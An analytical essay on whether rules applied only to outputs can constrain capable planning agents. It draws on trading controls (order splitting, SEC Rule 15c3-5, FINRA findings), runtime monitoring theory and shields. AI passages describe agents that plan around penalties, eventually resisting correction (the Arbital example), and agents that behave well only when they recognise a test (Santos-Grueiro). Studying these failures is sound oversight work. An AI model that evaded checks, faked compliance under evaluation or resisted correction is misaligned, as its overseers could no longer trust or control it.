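# Can Rules on Outputs Alone Constrain a Capable Planning Agent?

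## What a rule on outputs is and how an agent can plan around it

An output rule is a rule about what an agent does or sends, enforced without access to how the agent decided. For example, a stock exchange might reject every order above a certain value, or a company might let an AI agent work on its computers but block the command to delete files. Such rules cost little to enforce, anyone can inspect them, and they work the same way on a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network that nobody fully understands. But they may not constrain a planning agent, which is a person or program that chooses actions by predicting their results, including how a check will respond. Such an agent can look for a permitted route to the result the check was meant to prevent.

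Much of the evidence comes from automated trading, where brokers, exchanges and regulators have spent decades setting limits on orders and finding out what gets past them. In March 2016, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed the separate risk systems that restrict what trading programs can do. Lumifer wrote that a simple gatekeeper, one line of code that rejects any trade larger than "a gazillion", is not an AI system and has none of an AI system's complexity or opacity. Torchlight_Crimson answered that the AI would then split the trade in two, each half just under a gazillion. Lumifer replied that the subject was present-day trading systems, not malicious future ones, and that the people running a network that kept evading its limits would notice and correct it, since people do look at the trades.

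Lumifer's case is stronger than the quick rebuttal suggests. Lumifer added that in most trading systems of the time, the sophisticated part only predicted prices. It had no concept of trades, dollars or position limits, and fairly simple code turned its predictions into orders. A program like that cannot plan around a filter, because the filter plays no part in anything it predicts. The opposing claim, that an opaque learning system will learn to get large trades through if it is given a reason to, can also be true. But by the end of the thread, Lumifer's case no longer relied on the one-line filter. It relied on people who read the sequence of trades and people who could open the model and change it.

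An overseer can examine a single action, such as one order, or a sequence of actions, up to the full record of a run, which computer scientists call a trace. The overseer can also examine the agent's reasoning, such as a trader's emails, a program's source code, or the text a language model writes before it acts. Output rules cover single actions and sequences, but not reasoning. A check on single actions can stop an action before it happens. A check on sequences needs memory, and the step that completes a harmful sequence may be identical to the harmless steps before it, a problem defined precisely in formal work on monitors.

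### How an order reaches an exchange

Suppose a fund's trading program places an order to buy shares. The order is a short message that names the stock, the number of shares, whether to buy or sell, and usually the worst price the fund will accept. It passes through the fund's order system to a broker, whose software checks it against a set of limits, and then to the exchange, which applies its own limits before matching it with another order. A pre-trade control is an automated check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The trader, the broker or the exchange can run such controls, according to FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association. Many of them check an order's notional value, which is the number of units multiplied by the price. A hard limit blocks the order, while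 a soft limit raises a warning that the person or program placing the order can override. Post-trade surveillance is the search of completed orders and trades for signs of misconduct, and it can cover many orders at once.

FIA says localized pre-trade controls are meant to prevent inadvertent activity resulting from unauthorized access, system failures and errors. A limit on order size serves that purpose if it reliably catches a trader who typed three extra zeros, whether or not it would stop someone who meant to send the order.

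Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, but not when software only chooses where to send it. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), wrote the briefing for national supervisors, whose practices had diverged on pre-trade controls and other matters. The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

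### Splitting as ordinary practice

The split trade that Torchlight_Crimson presented as a trick is how large investors trade every day on real exchanges. A big buy order uses up the shares on offer at the best price, so the buyer pays more for the rest. To limit this, traders divide the large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and send them one after another. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo stock exchange, gives the example of a trader who wants 100 units and sends ten orders for 10 units each.

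In *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts*, Sato and Kanazawa (2023) measured how common order splitting is, using Tokyo stock orders from 2012 to 2020 that carried account identifiers. A trader who chose between buying and selling by coin toss would produce mostly short runs of the same choice, whereas a trader working through a parent order produces long ones. Sato and Kanazawa classed traders as splitters if their orders formed too few runs for chance to explain, at the 1 percent significance level. Typically, about a quarter of the traders in a stock qualified, and they sent about 80 percent of the market orders, which are orders to trade at once at the best available price. The test can't distinguish splitting from repeated buying or selling for unrelated reasons, but the scale leaves little doubt that splitting is normal.

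Sometimes traders split an order because of the limit itself. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London trading company, mainly over failures in its trading controls, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trade from May 2018. A client wanted to move a shareholding from a competing bank to Citigroup, which meant that Citigroup would buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares, one and a half times the stock's average daily volume, at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it accepted no single order above EUR 20 million. Citigroup's execution staff then split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and submitted both.

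The larger order, for 2,000,000 shares, reached the closing auction with no limit on its price. The smaller one arrived too late, and staff did not see until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. Without that sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning and left Citigroup with a loss of USD 2.7 million. Nobody was evading anything, and Citigroup's internal review concluded that the software should have been able to split such orders by itself, not that staff should have traded less to respect the limit. The firm later added checks against each exchange's limits and functions to avoid breaching them. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports this without objection and itself treats splitting as the necessary response to such a limit. The size limit had stopped one large order but not the order that moved the market.

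### One limit and its repairs

If a broker rejects any order above USD 10 million, an agent whose goal is to buy USD 100 million of one stock can send ten orders of USD 10 million, all of which comply. The limit barely hinders the agent, which would probably have split the purchase anyway to avoid moving the price.

The broker adds a cumulative limit of USD 20 million a day. The rule now needs a running total and a clock, and it stretches the purchase to five days. But if the agent can open five accounts, it can finish in one day again. In general, an agent with *m* accounts can buy up to 20 × *m* × *d* million dollars of shares in *d* days, and the broker controls only the 20. To fix this, the broker must add up the orders from all accounts under common control, but an order does not reliably show who controls the account it came from. Even then, the agent might avoid buying shares by using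 swaps and similar contracts that give an investor the same exposure as owning them. Citigroup's Delta One desk sold such contracts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. A rule that covered them would have to convert every product into a common measure of exposure, across every firm that sells them.

Each repair requires the rule to measure something broader, which is harder to observe. Going from one account to several on the Tokyo exchange is a small example. Sato and Kanazawa note that the exchange caps the number of submissions from each virtual server (roughly, an account) in a fixed interval, and that some high-frequency traders hold several servers to avoid the cap. To study individual traders, the researchers had to work out which servers belonged to the same trader. They looked for orders submitted from one server and cancelled from another, which suggests a common owner.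 This works on traders who are not hiding, but a trader could avoid detection by cancelling each order from the server that sent it. The method also can't track a client who trades through several firms.

American regulators went through nearly the whole sequence of repairs. In 1984 NASD, the self-regulatory body for US securities dealers, set up the Small Order Execution System (SOES) to give ordinary customers immediate trades at the best price. SOES capped orders at 1,000, 500 or 200 shares, depending on the stock, and its rules forbade splitting a larger order to fit. After the market crash of October 1987, NASD made participation compulsory for dealers in its main market. By 1988 it was seeing people who controlled several accounts make one decision and place a maximum-size order in each account at the same time. In response, NASD's *Notice To Members 88-61* said that orders from a "single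 investment decision" would count as one order, and that trades within any five minutes in accounts under the same control would be presumed to come from one decision. NASD then had to define control, which it did as discretion over the account, a power of attorney or personal ownership. For brokers' own staff, it also included the accounts of close relatives, including in-laws.

NASD changed the rules several more times. NASD's *Notice To Members 91-67* (1991) announced a wider definition of the professional accounts that SOES excluded, which now included patterns such as excessively frequent short-term trading. NASD's *Notice To Members 94-1* cut the maximum to 500 shares for all traders and still required orders from one decision to be added together. In 1999, NASD dropped the five-minute presumption. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-21* (1999) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission,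 the federal regulator, had objected to the lack of guidelines for rebutting the presumption, and that a change to the rules on dealers' quotes had made the protection less necessary. Splitting orders remained illegal, and someone who broke a 5,000-share order into five orders of 1,000 still faced discipline.

Whether trades come from a "single investment decision" depends on the trader's reasoning. The five-minute window was a proxy that a computer could measure, and it could err both ways. A trader who waited six minutes avoided the presumption, while an investor who made two separate decisions in four minutes fell under it and had no clear way to escape it. Without the window, the prohibition still depended on what the trader had decided, and enforcers had to establish that by other means.

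### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), makes a general argument about sequences of patches like this one. It starts with an agent that ranks some plan *X* highest. The designers dislike *X* and add a penalty meant to cover it. The rest of the ranking is unchanged, so the agent's new top choice may well be *X′*, a similar plan that falls just outside the penalty. The article calls *X′* the nearest unblocked strategy.

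The article gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. While its abilities are limited, it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers penalize that. It switches to cocaine, and once the programmers have penalized every banned drug, it invents a new one. After further patches, it builds a separate machine to administer heroin, then pays humans to administer it, then advertises it. After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well, until it becomes able to resist correction and finds a way to alter brains directly. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch covers everything, because the next loophole may be an option the agent cannot yet think of.

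Arbital lists three preconditions. The agent must be conducting a goal-directed search, so that the process that led to *X* can also lead to its neighbours. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbours. And the designers must lack a complete definition of what they want and do not want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because it has only nine squares. If an agent's goals rule out the centre, a person can check whether any other square works almost like it. Chess is far richer but fails the third condition, because a chess program can have an exact definition of winning. Its programmers therefore do not have to keep patching its criteria for good play.

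The argument concerns penalties inside an agent's own goals, while a trading limit sits outside the agent. The reasoning still applies, because an external block removes some of the means to a goal without changing the goal. The preconditions also help to sort the trading cases. If an exchange only wants to receive no single message above EUR 20 million, its rule fully defines what it wants to prevent, and Citigroup complied by sending two smaller orders. If the overseer wants to keep one buyer from moving the price, or to reserve a system for small customers, order size is only a rough sign of what it wants to prevent, and splitting the order defeats the rule's purpose.

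Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the article that he broadly agreed but doubted that anyone sensible would build a system to maximize something subject to a list of ad hoc exceptions, since that design looks doomed for many other reasons too. The article's author thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will search a rich space of options for the best one, and expected that they would, even when designed to avoid it. Christiano's point is useful to people who design agents, but less so to an exchange, which has to accept orders from agents that other people built.

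Arbital's proposed remedy is to limit an agent to conservative categories of approved strategies, instead of allowing everything conceivable except a set of prohibitions. This helps with novelty, because a drug that nobody has invented yet is not on the approved list, but it also excludes useful novelties. An approved list does not by itself prevent splitting. SOES already allowed only orders from public customers up to the maximum size, and each of the five 1,000-share orders in NASD's example could satisfy that rule. Arbital wants the list to contain whole strategies, so an overseer has to know which strategy an action belongs to. For SOES, that meant knowing which investment decision lay behind an order, which could not be determined from the order alone.

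## What a monitor that sees only actions can guarantee

Some requirements, unlike NASD's rule on split orders, depend only on what an agent does. A monitor can guarantee that some of these are met, however well the agent plans. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which requirements a simple monitor can enforce.

### Safety properties

Schneider's monitor watches a program one step at a time and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation occurs at a definite point in the program's run and cannot be undone later. The result does not cover tools that analyse a program's code before it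 runs, because they can use information about what the program might do.

The proof defines a policy broadly, as any condition on the whole set of runs that a program could produce. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it must be able to judge that run without reference to others. It also cannot see ahead, and the program might stop at any moment, so it cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that later steps will make it acceptable. Any run with an unacceptable beginning must therefore itself be unacceptable. Finally, the monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable.

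To put this formally, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ any run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ.

Every bad run has an initial part after which no continuation can make the run acceptable. The monitor must halt the program before it completes that part.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. The forbidden message may be identical to one the program sent a minute earlier, but the violation still happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A daily cap on purchases works the same way, except that the monitor keeps a running total.

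By contrast, a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service is not a safety property. A seller who has not delivered yet might still do so, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the seller would only ensure that the customer got nothing. Adding a deadline would make the rule a safety property, because it would be violated at a definite point, but the monitor might still be unable to enforce it. As Schneider points out about a similar rule on access to shared resources, time keeps passing after a monitor stops a program.

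### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert actions of their own. They required that such a monitor's output always comply with the policy, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already complies.

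Suppose a policy requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this without also stopping programs that were about to comply, because the first action breaks the policy until the audit happens. An edit automaton can withhold each action while responding to the program as if the action had gone through. It releases the withheld actions only when the audit arrives. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

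Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method can enforce any "renewal" property, provided that a computer can decide whether each finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some non-safety properties, including the audit rule.

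The method fails when an action needs a response from outside. A monitor cannot hold back an email and also see the reply to it. Delay can also change what an action does. Both problems are serious in trading. A broker's gate could hold a purchase until the matching sale arrived and then release the two together. This would not have prevented Citigroup's loss in 2018, because Citigroup did submit the matching sale and the exchange rejected it. There is no way to be sure that an exchange will accept an order without sending it, and the price may move while the order waits.

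### Requirements that span several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of the policies that a monitor cannot judge by watching single runs. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system could produce. One example is a limit on the average response time across all runs. Another is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. No single run can show whether noninterference holds, because that depends on what the other users would have seen without those actions.

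For rules like this, removing runs can even make a program that follows the rule break it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that requires this. Removing the first two options leaves a program that always outputs the secret bit, and so leaks it, although every remaining run was possible before.

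A monitor can enforce some hyperproperties if it keeps its records from one run to the next. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret as *k* shares, which together are enough to reconstruct it. The system may output individual shares, but it must never output all of them, even across different runs. A monitor with a record of the shares already released can block the last one, but without records from earlier runs it could miss the violation. More generally, Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation can be shown with at most *k* partial runs, the requirement reduces to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. A broker does something similar when it adds up a client's orders across several accounts.

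### Shields

When a requirement is a safety property, designers can build a monitor that intervenes before the step that completes a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed a filter called a shield for programs that learn by trial and error. The shield blocks any action after which a forbidden state might become unavoidable.

In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres could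 act too late, because a valve that had just opened would have to stay open.

To find such thresholds, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings, which may do anything that a simplified model of the tank permits. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system inside this set and blocks the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that no violation can occur as long as the model is correct, and that the shield interferes as little as possible, since every action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

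The best argument for output rules is the designers' proof that no sequence of actions the shield allows leads to the forbidden state. Because the proof covers every allowed sequence, it applies equally to a crude program and a brilliant planner, whatever either is trying to achieve and even if it has read the shield's code.

The model is hard to get right. It can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything that could really happen. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shields typically require designers to know how actions affect the safety-relevant parts of the environment, and designers seldom know this. Their shield guarantees safety across a set of possible transition probabilities, and they combine it with methods for estimating those probabilities from samples. For AI agents built on language models,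 Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, found that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons.

### A position limit that no agent can exceed

The gate can enforce some limits with hardly any model. Suppose a trading program may hold at most 1,000 shares of a stock. It holds 600 and has open orders to buy another 300, which the exchange has accepted but not yet filled. The gate counts both, so it admits orders for at most 100 more. If it counted only the 600 shares held, it would admit an order for 400, and the program could end up with 1,300.

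Let *p* be the number of shares held and *b* the number in open buy orders. The gate admits a new order for *q* shares only if *p* + *b* + *q* ≤ 1,000. The claim is that *p* + *b* never exceeds 1,000. This is true at the start, when the total is 900. Now suppose it is true at some moment, and consider what can happen next:

- The program submits a buy order. The gate admits it only if the new total is at most 1,000, and otherwise nothing changes.
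- The exchange fills *f* shares of an open buy order. Then *p* rises by *f* and *b* falls by *f*, so the total stays the same.
- An open buy order expires, or the exchange cancels it at the program's request. Then *b* falls.
- The program sells some shares. Then *p* falls.

In every case the total is still at most 1,000. By induction, this remains true after any number of events. Since *b* cannot be negative, *p* can never exceed 1,000.

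The proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses its orders. Splitting an order doesn't help the program. If it sends two orders for 100 shares each, the first brings the total to 1,000 and the gate rejects the second. The gate cannot stop the exchange from filling an open order, just as Schneider's monitor cannot stop the clock. So, like the shield on the water tank, the gate has to act earlier, when the order arrives.

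A planning agent that wants more than 1,000 shares therefore has to get around the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that every order passes through the gate, so an agent with an account at another broker could exceed the limit. Schneider similarly notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule against sending messages has to cover them all. Shares can also arrive without an order, as when a two-for-one stock split turns 600 shares into 1,200.

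The gate's records must also be accurate, and the agent must not be able to write to them. Suppose the program holds 600 shares and asks to cancel its open orders for 300 more, and the gate deducts those orders at once instead of waiting for the exchange to confirm. The gate then admits a new order for 400. If the exchange fills the old orders before it receives the cancellation, and then fills the new one, the program holds 1,300 shares. Counting open sell orders as if they had already been filled would also be a mistake, because a program could offer 500 shares at a price nobody will pay and then buy 500 more than the limit allows. An agent can exploit either mistake without breaking into anything, as long as it can predict how the gate will count.

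Engineers can check these assumptions without knowing how the agent thinks, but they will find it harder to be sure that the limit measures the harm that matters. The program could trade a million shares in a day without ever holding more than 1,000, or build up a much larger exposure through swaps. The limit may work well if the overseer wants to cap what the program can lose on the shares it holds, but the proof, though still valid, is much less useful if the goal is to stop the program from moving the price.

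### Limits on the probability of harm

Shields give weaker guarantees when a rule limits the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep every agent within such a limit without interfering with any that already comply.

In their counterexample, a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each of which has a harmless lever and a disastrous one. The rule allows a disaster with probability at most one half. An agent that would pull the disastrous lever in only one of the rooms complies with the rule, but an agent that would pull it in either room is certain to cause a disaster. When the coin lands heads and the agent reaches for the disastrous lever, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. Blocking the lever may interfere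 with a compliant agent, but a shield that allowed it in both rooms would let a noncompliant agent cause a disaster every time.

An overseer who could read the agent's whole policy would not have this problem. Without that access, a shield can be designed for the worst case on the branch it does not observe. Heck and colleagues built such shields, but in their experiments these permitted only the same actions as classical shields, which allow no avoidable risk. They also built safe shields that were much more permissive. In the coin example, a shield like that would allow the disastrous lever in one room and block it in the other.

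### Agents that leave the same trace

The coin example illustrates a general objection to output rules. Two agents with different intentions can produce the same trace, and a monitor that decides from the trace alone must treat them alike. For example, two programs might each buy 1,000 shares through the gate. One is building up a holding for a pension fund. The other is trying to push the share price up because it has a contract that pays out if the price rises. If their orders are identical, no rule on those orders can stop the second program without also stopping the first.

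The objection doesn't matter for the position limit, since both programs hold 1,000 shares and the rule doesn't concern their reasons. It does matter when an act is wrong partly because of its intent, as with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. It also matters when an overseer has to predict what an agent will do in circumstances the rules don't cover.

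Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies a formal version of this argument to tests of AI systems in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two agents behave identically in every situation a finite test can reach, but differently elsewhere, their test results have the same probability distribution, so no way of scoring the results can distinguish them. Collecting more data from the same test does not help. The theorem assumes that such pairs exist, which is plausible for systems as flexible as large language models.

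### Trials under chosen conditions

An overseer can reply that it could tell the agents apart by observing them under different conditions, without looking inside them. If the second program lost its contract, it would have no reason to keep buying, while the pension fund's program would carry on.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much such trials can reveal. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a numerical reward for each state it can reach, from its behaviour. In a single fixed environment, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The paper gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also place a smaller value on square *y* and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the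 path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away, then it must place some value on *y*.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can infer an agent's rewards in a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the maximum error. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point at which the agent switches, which gives the value of that state. Only the unit and zero point of the rewards remain undetermined, and these don't affect behaviour in any environment.

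The identical-trace argument is therefore much weaker against an overseer who can vary the conditions freely. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally on the same rewards in every trial. A planning agent may have a reason not to. If it recognizes a trial and cares about what happens afterwards, it can behave as the overseer would like until the trial is over. An agent that cared only about the outcome of the current trial would gain nothing by pretending, even if it recognized the trial.

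Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem using an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails, and a risky shortcut otherwise, will pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when it saw explicit signs of evaluation. Its behaviour differed when the signs were only implicit.

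The better an agent can tell trials from real use, the more its behaviour can differ between them. Let *I* be the mutual information between the agent's observations and whether it is in a trial, which measures how much the observations reveal. If trials and real use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). Suppose the agent's only clue is right 55 percent of the time. Then *I* is about 0.005 nats, and the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. If the agent can tell for certain, the bound allows completely different behaviour.

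An agent that can recognize a trial is a problem for Amin and Singh's approach, because the conditions that best tell two agents apart may seldom arise in ordinary work. An agent familiar with ordinary work could notice an artificial gamble or a wall that has moved, and clues can accumulate over a long trial. An overseer could make trials harder to recognize by varying the conditions of real work instead of simulating them, but then the agent could do real harm.

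The position gate avoids this difficulty because it applies to every real order and does not depend on inferences about the agent. Santos-Grueiro argues that an overseer who does need to infer an agent's goals cannot rely on behaviour alone if the agent can recognize tests, and that evidence from inside the system could help. But Santos-Grueiro also considers it an open problem to show that any particular internal feature reflects reliably good behaviour rather than just a habit that appears under test conditions.

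## The US market access rule: limits checked before an order is sent

The proof that no agent can exceed a position limit depends on every order passing through the gate. Until 2011, some orders reached American stock exchanges without any check by the broker responsible for them.

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through one. Each order carries a code that identifies the member, and the member is legally responsible for all trading under its code. As trading became faster, brokers let hedge funds and other customers use the code themselves. Some of these customers' orders still passed through the broker's systems. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, orders went straight to the exchange, and some brokers applied no filter to them, which traders called naked access. Sponsored access could save customers time and fees and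 keep their strategies private. But a broker that offered naked access might not know what a customer was trading under its code, and it could not stop the orders.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission ended naked access by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had proposed in January. Brokers had until 14 July 2011 to comply. Some had relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place. The SEC (2010) illustrated the danger with a program that malfunctions while sending 1,000 orders a second. If the average order is for 300 shares at $20 and nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cited the events of May 2010, when US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered, as an example of how fast trouble could spread, though it did not attribute the fall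 to naked access.

### One order through the checks

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but sets no numerical limits. Each broker chooses thresholds to suit its business, so the figures in this example are invented.

A fund has a $10 million credit limit with its broker. Today it has bought $6 million of shares, and it has open orders to buy another $2.5 million. Its program now sends an order for 20,000 shares at the current price of $50, a total of $1 million.

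The broker's software first confirms that the order comes from a person and an account the broker has authorized. It then checks the legal conditions an order must meet before it reaches the exchange. The exchange must not have halted trading in the stock, and no restriction may bar the fund from trading it. If the order were a short sale, which is a sale of borrowed shares, the software would also check that someone had located shares to borrow.

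The broker also checks orders for mistakes. Suppose it rejects any price more than 5 percent from the current quote, any order above 25,000 shares, and any third identical order within one second. The fund's order passes. The price check catches errors that size limits miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on notional value would treat them the same, and no size limit would stop an order for 2 shares. The duplicate check is harder to set because some programs repeat orders for good reasons. One commenter asked the SEC to drop or clarify it, but the SEC kept it and told brokers to consider each customer's type, trading patterns and order history.

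The last check is on credit. The fund's purchases, its open orders and the new order add up to $9.5 million, so the broker sends the order on. If the program sent the same order again a minute later, the total would be $10.5 million and the broker would reject the order.

Splitting an order would get past the size limit but not the credit limit, since ten $100,000 orders use as much credit as one $1 million order.

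One commenter wanted only completed trades to count towards the credit limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up a large exposure before its orders trade. But some active strategies trade on only a small share of the orders they send, so the SEC lets brokers discount open orders using a model of how many are likely to trade.

With that discount, the credit limit no longer guarantees that the fund's purchases will stay within it. If the broker counts the fund's open orders at 20 percent of their value, a fund that has bought $6 million of shares can have $20 million of orders open. If they all trade, it will have bought $26 million on a limit of $10 million. A sudden fall in prices could cause this by accident, and a planning agent could cause it on purpose by cancelling nearly all its orders for a month and then leaving new ones in place. The SEC told brokers to keep monitoring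 the accuracy of their models, but that monitoring would find nothing wrong during the month of cancellations.

A broker can also divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges and enforce each part separately. In the SEC's example, a customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each, and the broker may not raise the limit at one exchange when the customer leaves credit unused at another. This keeps the customer within the $1 million total without any shared record, but a customer who trades at only one exchange can use only a fifth of its credit.

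Each credit limit covers trading through only one broker, so a fund with accounts at three brokers has three limits. This is enough to protect each broker from its own customers' losses, but it doesn't cap the fund's overall effect on the market.

### Who controls the limits

The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. The SEC rejected a commenter's suggestion that a broker be able to buy a customer's own risk system and use it on that customer after disabling the customer's access. A broker may use software from an independent company or an exchange if it examines the software properly and only the broker can adjust the limits. It may not rely on anything the customer designed, built or maintains, because the customer would then in effect be policing itself. Customers may add stricter limits of their own.

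The position-limit proof required that the agent be unable to write to the gate's records. The SEC's rule is stricter, since it also keeps the agent's owner from writing the gate's code. But this separation is only between a broker and its customers. When a broker trades with its own money, the same firm owns the trading program and sets its limits.

The rule deals with this partly through review. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective and document the review, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Some commenters thought a risk or compliance officer should sign instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior manager to be accountable.

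### Why the rule leaves manipulation to surveillance

The market access rule covers every regulatory duty connected with access to an exchange, including the duty to watch for manipulation, but it does not require software to block manipulative orders. According to the SEC, a firm must check an order before the trade if that is the only time it can effectively comply with a duty. Trading halts, restricted securities, the conditions for special order types and the rules on short sales all meet this test. The SEC also requires firms to apply the financial limits before the trade, because losses can build up within seconds. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately, but they can examine the trades for fraud and manipulation later, "in a timely fashion as warranted by the facts and circumstances".

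The SEC did not argue for this division at length, but the reasons for it are fairly clear. Software can make every blocking decision from the order itself, some reference data and a few running totals, but it may not be able to identify manipulation from the same information. Commenters on the rule described marking the close, which means trading at the end of the day to move the closing price, as a scienter-based violation, one that depends on the trader's state of mind. An index fund that needs to buy at the closing price may send exactly the same order. Wrongly blocking an order also does more harm than a false surveillance alert, because it may lose an honest customer the trade, while the alert wastes an analyst's time.

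A broker may not have the information this surveillance requires. If its customer is another broker, many clients' trades can arrive combined in one account. The SEC therefore lets the first broker assign surveillance, by written contract, to the broker that knows the clients, although the first broker remains responsible. *A Return to Modesty*, a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that brokers cannot assign the financial limits this way. To enforce a credit limit, a broker needs to know how much its customer has bought, but not who the customer's clients are or what they intend.

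### How firms weakened the limits

FINRA, a self-regulatory body, publishes the problems its examiners find at brokers. The 2022 edition of its *Market Access Rule* describes basic ones. Some firms had no pre-trade limits on orders to certain trading venues. Others let a venue set the limits for them, and some of these firms weren't sure what their limits were and could not monitor during the day how much of each limit they had used.

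By the 2024 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the list included order limits that made no sense for the firm's business. A limit set too high is hard to notice because the software still runs and checks every order, even though it never rejects one.

All three editions of FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, including the one for 2026, describe firms without adequate procedures for reversing temporary limit increases. Suppose a broker raises the fund's credit limit from $10 million to $30 million for one busy day and forgets to lower it. The mistake may do no harm for months, until a faulty program has access to three times the intended credit. FINRA recommends approving and documenting each increase, and reviewing any automated controls meant to restore the original limits.

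Some firms also exempted whole types of order from their price checks. In 2024 FINRA found checks that skipped limit-on-close orders, which trade in the closing auction at a stated price or better. In 2026 it reported the same gap for market maker peg orders, whose prices adjust automatically as the market moves. An agent that knew of such an exemption could use the exempt type to send an order at almost any price.

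The 2026 edition describes two problems that the earlier editions do not. Some firms ran several risk systems and never combined the results, so a customer could send too many messages in total without any single system detecting it. Some firms did not review completed trades for manipulation at all. Because the rule leaves manipulation to surveillance, those firms were unlikely to catch it any other way.

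FINRA also describes a weakness in price checks when an order is split into smaller child orders. Suppose each child order to buy pushes the price up by 4 percent. Each one passes a check that it is within 5 percent of the latest price, but after five of them the price has risen by about 22 percent. FINRA recommends comparing every child order with the price at the time of the first. To do this, the broker has to know which child orders belong together, which is easy if its own software split the order and much harder if the customer did.

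FINRA doesn't report how many firms it examined or how many had each problem. The longer list in 2026 may reflect closer examination rather than worse controls.

### Penalties

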